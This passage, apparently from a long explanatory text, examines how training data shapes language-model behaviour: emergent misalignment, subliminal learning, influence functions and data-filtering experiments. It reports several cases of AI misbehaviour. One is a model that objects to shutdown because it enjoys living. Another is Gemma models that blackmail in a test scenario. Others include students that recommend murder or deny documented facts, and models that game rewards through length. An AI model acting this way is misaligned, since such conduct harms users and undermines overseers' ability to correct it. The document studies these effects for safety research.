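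So an examiner who read only the replies in the two training sets could not tell which set would harm the model's behaviour. Training on 500 different examples, repeated to give the same number of training steps, also had a weaker effect than training on all 6,000. This again suggests that no single example was responsible.

Betley, Cocola and colleagues found stranger cases in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). In one, they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. In other conversations, it then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the electrical telegraph as a recent invention. In another, they wrote 90 questions and answers containing details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each answer was harmless and didn't identify him on its own, so a reviewer checking them one at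 a time could reasonably approve all 90. The model trained on them took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers more generally.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, while following up work on models' self-awareness. But their training set consisted entirely of insecure code, and the later project used equally unusual data, so neither project shows how often ordinary training data has such effects. There is some evidence that ordinary data can have them. A 2026 lecture at MIT places emergent misalignment in a wider pattern that includes a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on a small, harmless-looking dataset can remove a model's safeguards. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* examines Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Training on Dolci or on a similar collection called Tulu 3 improved general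 performance but made the models more likely to comply with certain harmful requests, which the people who built the collections did not intend.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues passed a trait from one language model to another through data with no visible connection to it. They instructed the first model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that the student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before. The article's title quotes another student, whose teacher had learned harmful behaviour. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, this student recommended murder, although its training data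 did not mention violence.

Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's output, and companies do it routinely because it's cheap. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a trait generally passed from teacher to student only if both had started from the same model or very similar ones. They also proved a result that helps explain why, and a simplified version needs only a little algebra.

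Let θ₀ be the parameters that teacher and student both start with. Giving the teacher its trait moves its parameters by a small amount v, to θ₀ + v. Take any input x, such as a request for numbers, treat the model's output on it as a single number, and let g be the gradient of that output. The teacher's output on x then differs from the student's by about g · v, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. If the student takes one step to reduce half the square of this difference, its parameters change by

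Δ = η (g · v) g

To see whether the step takes the student towards the trait, compare its direction with v:

Δ · v = η (g · v)²

A square is never negative, so the step cannot move the student away from the teacher's change, and it usually moves the student towards it, whatever x was about. For example, suppose a model has two parameters. The first affects both owls and numbers, and the second affects only numbers. Giving the teacher its love of owls changes the first parameter by 0.1, so v = (0.1, 0). If g = (2, 1) and η = 0.1, then g · v is 0.2 and the student's parameters change by (0.04, 0.02), so learning about numbers has given the student 0.04 of the teacher's 0.1 owl change.

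A student with different starting parameters has a different g, and its first parameter may have nothing to do with owls. The second formula then no longer holds, and the step could move the student toward owls or away from them.

The proof covers one small training step in which the student has full access to the teacher's outputs. Real students take thousands of steps and see only the tokens the teacher chose. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* stresses that some transfer is expected when the student sees the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, but is harder to explain when the student sees only the chosen ones. In the study's experiments, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced most of the effect to what they call divergence tokens, the places in the data where teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens. These made up roughly 5 to 18 per cent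 of tokens. Rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the effect.

Blocking the visible route from teacher to student may leave another one open. *A balloon effect* (2026) compares two teachers, one that prefers ravens and one that prefers snails. The researchers forced both to write exactly the same number values, which made 92 to 93 per cent of the answers identical to the last character. The rest differed only in how many items the teacher wrote and where it split them. The two teachers' students still differed. In this experiment, however, the difference ran in the opposite direction to the trait, so the result shows that the teachers passed something on, but not that they passed on the preference for ravens.

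Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the phenomenon is general and attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's own unchanged. If they are right, a developer who fine-tunes all the parameters has less to worry about, though many developers use LoRA. But the algebra above does not depend on LoRA, and Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect without it, in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The objection therefore seems more likely to limit how often language models learn this way than to show that they can't.

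The need for a shared starting model also offers less protection than it seems to. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* describes a method for selecting part of a real dataset so that a model trained on it acquires a chosen behaviour. Some models took on a different persona, and others replied in a language that did not appear in the selection. The same selection worked on models with different architectures. Every example came from an ordinary dataset, and the effect came from which examples the researchers kept.

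### Traits that survive the removal of obvious examples

A model distilled from a badly behaved teacher may learn the bad behaviour even if the developer first removes the bad examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that a favourable attitude towards, for example, the United Kingdom can pass between unrelated families of models through training data, and that none of the eleven data-cleaning defences they tested reliably prevented this. Audits of the finished model sometimes detected that something was wrong.

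People disagree about how mysterious this is. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, asks whether the filters missed ordinary associations, such as London with rain or fish and chips. A commenter on *Subliminal learning across models*, a post about the same kind of transfer, guesses that it is "less spooky than subliminal learning because it's more predictable". The commenter also expects, with some uncertainty, that mixing in ordinary, well-behaved examples would make blatantly bad behaviour hard to produce. If the sceptics are right, a better filter might find the cause, whereas the owl experiment has no suspicious words to find.

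Conmy's own experiments are about traits that nobody planted, so they are closer to what a company might run into. He collected a teacher model's answers to 20,000 varied prompts and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student came from a different model family, which should mostly rule out subliminal learning.

For the first trait, the teacher was one of Google's Gemma models, which tends to express despair when users keep telling it that it is wrong. A student trained on its answers picked up a milder form of the trait. Conmy had another model score every prompt and answer for negative emotion and removed everything that scored 1 or more out of 10. A student trained on the remaining examples still expressed more distress than one trained on a Llama model's answers. A stricter filter removed about twice as many examples but only lowered the average distress score from 0.68 to 0.63 on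 a scale of 0 to 10.

The second trait was blackmail. In a test scenario designed by Anthropic, a model that handles a company's email discovers an affair and can use it as leverage. Another Gemma model chose blackmail almost every time. The student, an Nvidia model, did so in 4.7 per cent of runs before training and about 26 per cent afterwards. Conmy deleted 844 role-play prompts, which seemed the likely cause, but the rate stayed at 26 per cent. When he kept the prompts but replaced Gemma's answers with those of a model that rarely blackmails, the rate fell to 8.7 per cent.

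Deleting the examples did nothing, while rewriting them had a large effect. The six cases about the lie show the same pattern. Deleting case 1 leaves "wrong" ahead by three to two, while relabelling it as "acceptable" produces a tie, because relabelling takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Something like this may explain Conmy's result. The rest of the 20,000 answers may have contained enough of Gemma's manner to sustain the blackmail until some examples counteracted it. If so, the success of the rewrite doesn't show that the role-play answers were the original source.

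His third trait supports the same conclusion. A Qwen model, made by Alibaba, often denies documented facts that the Chinese government disputes. Conmy trained a small Llama model on its answers after removing the 4 examples, out of 20,000, that a filter flagged as sensitive about China. Even so, the share of these facts that the Llama model denied rose from about 1 per cent to about 35 per cent. Adding 660 questions about China with an honest model's answers reduced it to about 5 per cent. So he corrected the behaviour without finding where in the data it came from.

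These results come from one researcher, with few repetitions, and the traits do not always transfer. Blackmail, for instance, did not transfer to a Qwen student at all. Conmy also does not settle the underlying cause. He says it was not obvious beforehand that role-play mattered for blackmail, and suspects that making such connections may need human judgement.

### Attempts to name a hidden trait

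When reading the examples is not enough, software may be able to predict what they will teach. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict unintended behaviour before training. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) provides a way to score such predictions. A language model acting as an auditor reads a fine-tuning dataset and ranks its guesses about what training on it would change. A guess gets full marks only if it names both the right subject and the right direction, and answering "none" counts as a miss if a hidden behaviour exists. Some datasets may have no notable effect, so the auditor also has reason not to report a hidden trait in every dataset.

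Other researchers look at how a model responds to the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares a model's internal activity on ordinary number lists with its activity on lists that carry a preference for some animal. The activity gave no sign of the animal, but the gradients sometimes did. When the researchers had given the teacher its preference by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, the gradients correlated with that pattern. When they had simply told the teacher to like the animal, the gradients revealed nothing useful. Even where the correlation appeared, the researchers write that they would have been unlikely to identify the signal if they hadn't already known which pattern to look for. The chatbot's developers would be in a harder position, since they don't know which trait to look for.

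*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) observes that most earlier ways of preventing subliminal learning require knowing the trait. A method called STIFLE tries to avoid this requirement by comparing the parameter changes that several datasets from the same teacher produce. If one dataset consists of numbers and another of computer code, whatever the changes have in common is more likely to come from the teacher than from the subject matter. The method needs several datasets from one teacher, so a developer who has only a single downloaded file of unknown origin cannot use it.

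It may be easier to read the trait from the student after training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) does this for the part of an image generator that processes text. Its method scores 12,688 English words by how strongly LoRA's changes to the student promote each one. The word for the hidden trait ranked first for most students and in the top ten for all of them. It ranked first for 14 of 15 students with a hidden colour preference, even though the preference never showed in their pictures. The method doesn't need the training data, which would help an outsider. But these traits were things like a colour or "polka dots", and it is much less clear which word would reveal a habit of telling exhausted people to put themselves first.

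Knowing which trait a model has learned does not identify the training examples that taught it. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested whether data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, could find such examples. They tried three gradient-based methods on three language models. The methods picked out the responsible examples in some settings but did little in others, so the researchers concluded that data attribution was not reliable for this purpose.

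## Estimating which training examples caused a behaviour

The methods that Weckbecker and colleagues found unreliable for hidden traits are all meant to estimate how a behaviour would change if a given training example were missing. With enough money, the chatbot's developers could measure this change directly. They would choose a number f to represent the behaviour, such as the probability that the model tells the exhausted man he may stop giving the tablets. They would then train the model once on all N examples and once without the given example. The difference between the two values of f is that example's influence.

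Retraining once for every example quickly becomes too expensive. If the developers have 5,000 fine-tuning conversations and one training run takes an hour, leaving out each conversation in turn takes about seven months. They would also need several runs per conversation, because random starting values and the order of the data may change f by more than a single example does. Repeating pretraining thousands of times would be far too expensive, since one run already cost millions of dollars in 2023, according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023).

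Removing examples one at a time would also miss joint effects like those in the six cases about a lie. The Shapley value accounts for these by averaging an example's effect over every group of other examples it could join. But this takes a training run for every possible subset of the data, as Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bergson*. The six cases would need 64 runs, and a hundred examples would need more than 10³⁰.

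### Replacing retraining with calculus

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. Frank Hampel introduced them in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The derivation assumes that training has minimised the average loss, J(θ).

Instead of removing an example z outright, give it a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). The best parameters now depend on ε. At the lowest point the gradient is zero:

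∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

As ε rises from zero, the parameters shift so that the sum stays at zero. The shift changes the first term at the rate H dθ/dε. Here H is the Hessian, a table that lists how fast each entry of the gradient changes when each parameter changes. The second term grows at the rate ∇L(z, θ). The two rates must cancel, which gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. Multiplying by ∇f, the gradient of the behaviour, turns the change in the parameters into a change in f. Each example has a weight of 1/N in the average loss, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N, and the minus signs cancel:

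change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

In this formula, ∇L(z, θ) measures how the example was still pushing the parameters when training ended, and ∇f measures how the behaviour depends on each parameter. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. When many other examples constrain a parameter, the loss curves steeply along it, so one example can hardly change its value.

Suppose one parameter affects the tone of every reply and has a curvature of 10, while another affects only replies to carers and has a curvature of 0.5. A training example about tone pushes the first parameter with a strength of 3, and a conversation with a carer pushes the second with a strength of 1. If the behaviour depends equally on both parameters, the tone example seems to matter three times as much, judging by the pushes alone. Inverting H here means dividing each push by its parameter's curvature,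 which gives 0.3 for the tone example and 2 for the conversation with the carer, so the estimate now ranks the conversation with the carer higher.

The formula also needs a measure of behaviour that changes smoothly. A verdict that jumps from "wrong" to "acceptable" has no useful gradient, so an investigator has to choose a graded measure underlying the verdict. Grosse and colleagues use the log probability that the model gives one particular reply, word for word. This measure is precise, but it depends on phrasing as well as ethics. A training example could make the harmful reply about the tablets more probable just by teaching the model to open with sympathy.

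### The estimate on the six cases

The six cases are simple enough that we can compare the estimate with the truth. The model has one parameter θ, its score for "wrong". Each case has the label y = 1 if the judge called the lie wrong and y = 0 if the judge called it acceptable, and the loss is ½(θ − y)². The average loss is lowest when θ equals the share of cases labelled "wrong", which is 4/6, or 0.667. The gradient for each case is θ − y, which rises by 1 when θ rises by 1, so H is 1. The behaviour is the score itself, so ∇f is also 1.

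For case 1, the gradient is 0.667 − 1 = −0.333. Dividing this by six gives an estimated change of −0.056. If the developers remove case 1, three of the remaining five cases are labelled "wrong", so the score falls to 0.6 and the true change is −0.067.

| Cases removed | Estimated change in the score | Sum of the true changes for each case alone | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | −0.056 | −0.067 | −0.067 |
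| Case 5 | +0.111 | +0.133 | +0.133 |
| Cases 1 and 2 | −0.111 | −0.133 | −0.167 |
| Cases 1, 2 and 3 | −0.167 | −0.200 | −0.333 |

The estimate is slightly too small when one case is removed, and only half the true change when three are removed. For three cases, it predicts that the score will fall by 0.167, from 0.667 to 0.5, which is a tie. The score actually falls to 0.333, and the verdict becomes "acceptable". A developer who trusted the estimates would look for a fourth case to remove when three were enough.

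Measuring each case exactly would not have solved this, because the true changes from removing each case alone add up to only −0.200. Each removal gives the remaining cases more weight, which a sum of separate effects does not include. In this model, the true change equals the estimate divided by the share of the data that remains. With one case in a million removed, the error is negligible. With a fifth of the data removed, the true change is 25 per cent larger than the estimate, and with half removed it is twice as large.

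Neural networks have no such neat correction, yet most practical methods add up the effects of single examples. Quirke and colleagues state that all the methods in their software library assume the effect of removing a set of examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one. A ranking of single examples is therefore a reasonable place to start looking for an influential group, but it can give a badly wrong estimate of the group's effect.

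### Cheaper versions of the estimate

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it would have about 2.7 sextillion entries, too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC, a method that treats each layer of the network separately. It represents a layer's curvature with two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its output, and then corrects the scale in each direction. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, the full table would have a trillion entries, and the two small ones have a million each. An older method, LiSSA, was about as accurate in their tests, but it needed a long calculation for every new behaviour, whereas EK-FAC does most of the heavy computation once per model.

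To rank a whole pretraining corpus, an investigator still has to calculate the training gradient of every text in it, which takes as much compute as pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues reduced the compute needed by handling dozens of behaviours in one pass, but even so searched only a fraction of the corpus.

TracIn, a method from 2020, drops the Hessian and follows the steps of training. One step on example z changes the parameters by −η ∇L(z, θ), so it changes the loss on another example z′ by about

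−η ∇L(z′, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

If z′ is the bad answer about the tablets, a large positive dot product means that learning z also made the model more likely to give that answer. TracIn adds up these products over copies of the model saved during training. Many researchers now use only the final copy and compare the directions of the two gradients, which takes even less computation but ignores earlier stages of training. TRAK (2023) saves memory by reducing each gradient to a short list of random combinations of its entries, which roughly preserves the dot products. It also averages over several trained models to reduce the effect of chance.

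In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object to any use of parameter gradients. They argue that each example's effect is spread over billions of parameters and gets lost in noise, and that a change to a single parameter can't be interpreted. Their method, RepT, instead uses the model's internal activity at one chosen layer. For each example, it records the activity at the last token of the prompt, which should summarise what the user asked. It also records how the activity at the start of the reply would have to change to make that reply more likely (the representation gradient). RepT joins the two records and looks for training examples whose joint record points in nearly the same direction as the one for the bad answer. It can then score the individual words in those examples.

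To test RepT, Li and colleagues planted a small set of harmful conversations in a much larger set of ordinary ones, fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and checked which methods could find the planted conversations. With a Llama 2 model, planted conversations made up 99.6 per cent of RepT's top 100, compared with 42.5 per cent for the best rival method and 5.6 per cent for a standard influence function. These scores measure how well a method distinguishes harmful conversations from harmless ones. If all the planted conversations were equally harmful but only half had much effect on the model, we could not tell from the score which half RepT had found.

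### The model that objected to being shut down

Before 2023, researchers had used influence functions only on models with up to about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to four of Anthropic's research models, which had 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one conversation they studied, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning.

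For the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely ship's computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another highly ranked text described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These passages share few words with the assistant's reply, but both concern a wish to keep living or operating. For the smallest model, the top texts included a history of Anglican bishops in America and an article on Israeli coalition politics. They contained words such as "existing" and "continue" but were otherwise unrelated to the subject.

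The same difference appeared with other behaviours, so Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly. This matters particularly for ethical behaviour, because a developer might find the source of a small model's bad answer by searching the training data for shared words, but the source of a larger model's bad answer could be a novel about something else.

Two further replies came from an assistant playing a power-seeking AI. The most influential texts for the largest model were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI. Grosse and colleagues take this as support for the view that the model was imitating descriptions of such systems, and as weak evidence that it was not planning to gain power. They also give the main reason for doubt, which is that if an ability to plan had come from a great many texts, each would have had little influence and none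 would have appeared near the top of the list.

No single text had much influence. An influence value of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of the text multiplied the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. In the eight behaviours whose values Grosse and colleagues plotted, no text reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to an increase of about 11 per cent. If Anthropic had deleted the scene with Hal from the training data, the model would probably still have objected to being shut down. Famous quotations were an exception, and their top texts always contained the passage itself. This was a useful check on the method because the source of a famous quotation is already known.

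Estimated influence also depended, surprisingly, on word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a country and asked who its first president was. A text that mentioned the office before the name had a strong estimated influence on the answer, but one that gave the name first had much less. If ethical advice works the same way, a forum post that says "put yourself first" before mentioning exhaustion might get a low score, even though a human reader would consider it just as relevant.

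These rankings are also only indirect evidence about the behaviour that prompted them. The assistant was larger than any of the four models and had been fine-tuned, while the rankings covered only pretraining. They can suggest where the assistant got the material for its objection, but not why it objected instead of consenting.

### What the estimate measures in a deep network

Grosse and colleagues did not check their rankings by retraining. Retraining would have taken too much compute, and earlier researchers, including Basu and colleagues in 2021, had already found that influence functions poorly predict the results of retraining deep networks. The derivation of influence functions assumes that there is one best set of parameters and that training reached it, but usually neither is true.

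In an earlier example, the phrases "in secret" and "from a parent" always appeared together, so only the sum of their weights affected the loss. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount would leave the loss unchanged. The curvature in that direction is therefore zero, and inverting H would mean dividing by zero.

In 2022, Juhan Bae and colleagues traced most of the error to these failed assumptions. They found that influence functions instead approximate the result of making the finished model slightly worse (or better) at one example, while penalising changes in its outputs on the training data and movement in its parameters. In the formula, this replaces H⁻¹ with (G + λI)⁻¹, where G is a version of the curvature that is never negative and λ sets the penalty for moving the parameters. In the example of the two phrases, λ takes the place of the zero, so the calculation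 works, but only by assuming that the model stays near the weights it happened to end up with.

So a developer who asks what the model would be like if it had never read a certain forum thread instead finds out what would happen if the finished model partly unlearned that thread. The answers could differ greatly if the thread mattered early in training, for example by starting an association that thousands of later texts strengthened. Grosse and colleagues expected their method to miss sudden reorganisations of this kind. They tested EK-FAC against the quantity that Bae and colleagues had defined, and left open how well that quantity describes real training.

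### Removing bad advice and training again

An experiment can settle whether the rankings are useful despite this. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran one on emergent misalignment, reported in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education. Each contains 6,000 examples, of which they used 5,900 for training. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on one dataset at a time.

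They then asked the model 44 questions, most of them far from the training topic. The questions included what it would do as ruler of the world and what to do about a child who might have swallowed a battery. The model answered each question ten times, and a second language model rated every answer from 0 to 9 for how well it fitted human values. Paulo and colleagues counted anything below 3 as misaligned. More than 95 per cent of answers were acceptable before the fine-tuning, but about 45 per cent were misaligned after training on the career advice.

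To calculate influence, the researchers needed a gradient for "gives harmful answers" that did not also capture the habit of giving advice or writing English. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was from the average for the same question, so whatever the good and bad answers had in common largely cancelled out. They scored the training examples with EK-FAC and, separately, with the simpler method of comparing gradient directions.

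Paulo and colleagues then ran the retraining test. They trained twelve models for each filter, using four random seeds and three data orders, to reduce the chance that luck explained the result. The table gives the results for career advice.

| What they removed from the training data | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 45% |
| A random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
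| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | No significant change |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | About 47% |

WildGuard, a classifier that recognises harmful requests and replies, here represents the obvious strategy of deleting whatever looks worst. This strategy achieved almost nothing, while filtering by influence could move the result in either direction. The increase to almost 55 per cent should worry anyone who cleans training data by hand, because deleting 1,180 examples made the model worse even though every example in the set was bad advice.

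The comparison was less one-sided when Paulo and colleagues used a more ordinary dataset, with equal amounts of bad and good advice. WildGuard changed the misalignment rate about as much as EK-FAC did. WildGuard also distinguished good advice from bad almost perfectly, while EK-FAC made many more mistakes. But removing the examples EK-FAC selected left the models slightly less misaligned than removing those WildGuard selected. A method can therefore be better at choosing which examples to remove even if it is worse at recognising bad ones, which is the skill the RepT test measured.

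The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. Paulo and colleagues divided the data into ten equal groups by estimated influence and trained models on each group separately. Misalignment generally rose with influence. Models trained on the top group were about 20 percentage points more misaligned than models trained on a random tenth of the data, and models trained on the bottom group were about 20 points less misaligned. But even training only on low-scoring examples usually produced a misaligned model.

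The top-ranked fifth of the data accounted for only about 5 of the 45 points, probably because the examples are largely interchangeable. Training on a random 5 per cent of the data, or 295 examples, reproduced roughly the full rate of misalignment. The dataset contains twenty portions of that size, and each might have been enough alone, so removing four still leaves sixteen. This is a larger version of the problem with groups in the six cases. Filtering by influence can therefore weaken such a fault without removing it.

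### Whose influence it is

Attributions depend on the model used to compute them. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the calculation for OLMo 3 with different random seeds, the rankings had correlations between 0.75 and 0.85, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Correlations between different models were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for the car advice, and some were negative for careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from a Qwen or Llama model still worked somewhat, but usually less well than using OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families.

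A company that hopes to save money by tracing a fault in a small model and applying the answer to a large one therefore risks identifying the wrong training examples. An outside investigator who has the training data but has to use a different model as a stand-in runs the same risk.

Paulo and colleagues also tried to find out what distinguished the influential examples, but say they have no convincing explanation. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more influence, but only moderately, and selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence.

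Their published examples show why this is hard. One of the most influential replies tells someone unemployed for three years to claim they were working undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential tells an engineer whose mental health is suffering that no well-being programmes exist for people in that job, and recommends more technical courses. Many reviewers would consider the second reply more harmful, because someone in distress might believe it. So the ranking gives developers a list of examples to remove but no principle for writing better ones.

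### How well the scores predict retraining

Quirke and colleagues compared several methods on the same task. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, then trained it another 400 times on altered versions of the data. For each altered version, they added up the scores of the examples to predict how well the model would do on 50 test texts, then compared the predicted ranking with the actual one.

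| Method | How it works | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the entire training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments and approximates each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Uses the final model and an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Uses the final model and compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published in 2025, treats training as one long calculation whose inputs include a weight for each example and whose output is the behaviour. It works backwards through every step to find how the behaviour depends on each weight. It doesn't assume that training reached the lowest loss, and it accounts for when each example appeared in training. Its near-perfect result suggests that the older methods do badly mainly because they approximate the training run crudely. Adding up the scores also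 worked well, at least for the alterations in this test.

MAGIC takes a lot of computing time. It also needs the intermediate states of a training run that it can repeat exactly, so it cannot trace the pretraining of a model that somebody has only downloaded. Quirke and colleagues have used it on something closer to a real safety problem. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on text about biosecurity and used MAGIC to find the tokens that contributed most to what it learned about the subject. Removing the top 10 per cent of tokens and retraining raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10 per cent.

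EK-FAC could have a correlation of only 0.257 in one test and still succeed on the bad advice because the two tests measured different things. Quirke and colleagues looked at how the model predicted individual pieces of text, where chance and small errors in the scores have large effects. Paulo and colleagues removed hundreds of examples at once and averaged over many questions and twelve training runs, which makes a weak signal detectable. This suggests that the chatbot's developers could use EK-FAC to choose a few hundred suspicious conversations, but not to blame any particular one.

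### Searching by wording or meaning

Many developers would search the training data for text that resembles the bad answer instead of computing gradients. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, searches trillions of tokens of training data for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. Other search tools score documents by the rare words they share with the answer, or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

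Search can cover a whole corpus, while Grosse and colleagues could only cover a fraction of one with influence functions. Search also doesn't depend on assumptions about curvature, and anyone can confirm a match by reading it. If the chatbot repeated a line from a carers' forum, a word-for-word search would probably find the thread in seconds, even if the line appeared thousands of times in the corpus and each copy therefore had hardly any influence.

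But a match shows only that the words were available to learn. A leaflet that quotes "put yourself first" to warn carers against stopping anyone's medicine would match just as well as the forum thread. Search would also have missed the insecure code that led a model to praise dictators in the original emergent misalignment experiment, because the code shares no words or topic with that praise. Grosse and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when, to save time, they used shared words to preselect 10,000 texts for each behaviour. They warn that this step misses some of the most interesting cases, where the model generalised from a text on an abstractly related subject.

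Comparing embeddings helps with synonyms and related topics, but it still measures resemblance rather than effect. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets to test how far twelve methods agree. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, embeddings or shared words. The gradient rankings had almost no correlation with the embedding rankings.

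They also tried a less demanding test: predicting from one method's scores which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Only methods of the same type consistently predicted each other with more than 75 per cent accuracy. Between types, the only pairs to exceed 65 per cent matched a method based on shared words with one based on embeddings. An investigator therefore cannot safely use a search that needs little compute to narrow the data before running a compute-intensive gradient method, because the search may discard the examples that the gradient method would have ranked first.

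When Schoenegger and Roth read the top results themselves, they found that word matching often responded to stock phrases in the instructions, such as a template that tells the model to adopt a persona. Methods based on gradients and internal activity grouped examples by the kind of reply they called for, which is closer to what someone tracing ethical behaviour wants. But these methods sometimes placed refusals of dangerous requests beside statements about the date on which the model's knowledge ends, presumably because both tell the user what the model cannot do. A developer tracing a mistaken refusal might therefore get a list of examples about dates, and would have to find out whether those examples had taught the model to refuse or had only produced gradients or internal activity similar to a refusal's.

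Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to check which ranking was right, so their results show that the methods disagree but not which one to believe. They warn that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. If the bank with the falling approval rates had to account for its model, it could try several methods and publish the ranking with the fewest embarrassing loans at the top. An investigator with access to the data could test that ranking by removing the loans each method ranked highest and retraining the model.

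## Tracing behaviour that was learned from rewards

The bank's loans existed before the model did, so an investigator can remove some of them and train again on the rest. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed collection, because the model learns from its own attempts and training changes it between batches. If an investigator removes one early attempt and continues training from there, the slightly different model will write and learn from different attempts, and many of the later examples in the original run will never exist in the new one.

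Reading an attempt is also less informative than reading a fine-tuning example, because the attempt's effect depends on its score. The chatbot's advice about the heart tablets might therefore come from a rule for giving rewards, a fault in the grader, or an early attempt that happened to score well.

### One update with four attempts

Suppose a user asks the chatbot how to arrange a week of paid care for his father. The chatbot writes four replies, and a grader marks them out of 10 for accuracy and completeness. Two of the replies happen to open by telling the user to put himself first, which doesn't affect their marks.

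Training computes each reply's advantage by subtracting the average score, which is 5, from the reply's score. Let one parameter, w, control the opening, so that the model uses the phrase with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At the start w is 0, so q is 0.5. Under the simple reinforcement learning loss given earlier, a reply with the phrase pushes w by its advantage times 1 − q, and a reply without it pushes w by its advantage times −q.

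| Reply | Tells the user to put himself first | Score | Advantage | Push on w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | Yes | 8 | +3 | +1.5 |
| Accurate but incomplete | Yes | 6 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Vague | No | 4 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | No | 2 | −3 | +1.5 |

The average push is 1. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 0.1 and the probability of the phrase rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent, although the grader never rewarded it. Half of the push comes from the two replies that do not contain the phrase, because making them less likely makes the phrase more likely. An investigator who searched the attempts for "put yourself first" would miss those two replies.

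Over many updates, luck of this kind tends to cancel out. If the phrase had appeared in both the best reply and the worst one, the four pushes would have added up to zero. A habit that keeps growing is usually connected to the score in some steady way. The average push is the covariance between the habit and the score, a standard measure of how far two things rise and fall together. An investigator who has the scores can therefore look for a reward that tends to accompany the habit, without identifying any single attempt as the cause.

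Length is a familiar example. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how people tend to rate longer replies more highly. Reward models learn this pattern from the ratings, and language models then learn to write longer replies whether or not the extra text helps.

Luck matters more when a behaviour is rare. If the model does something in 1 per cent of its attempts, a group of four attempts has about a 4 per cent chance of containing it, and the grader can't reward it until it appears. If rewarding one lucky attempt and later ones like it raises the rate to 5 per cent, the chance per group rises to about 19 per cent, and the grader has many more opportunities to reward the behaviour. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) links the success of this kind of training to whether the starting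 model is already likely enough to produce the desired behaviour. The same should hold for undesired behaviour, so an investigator who finds the reward that strengthened a fault may still have to find out which earlier stage introduced it.

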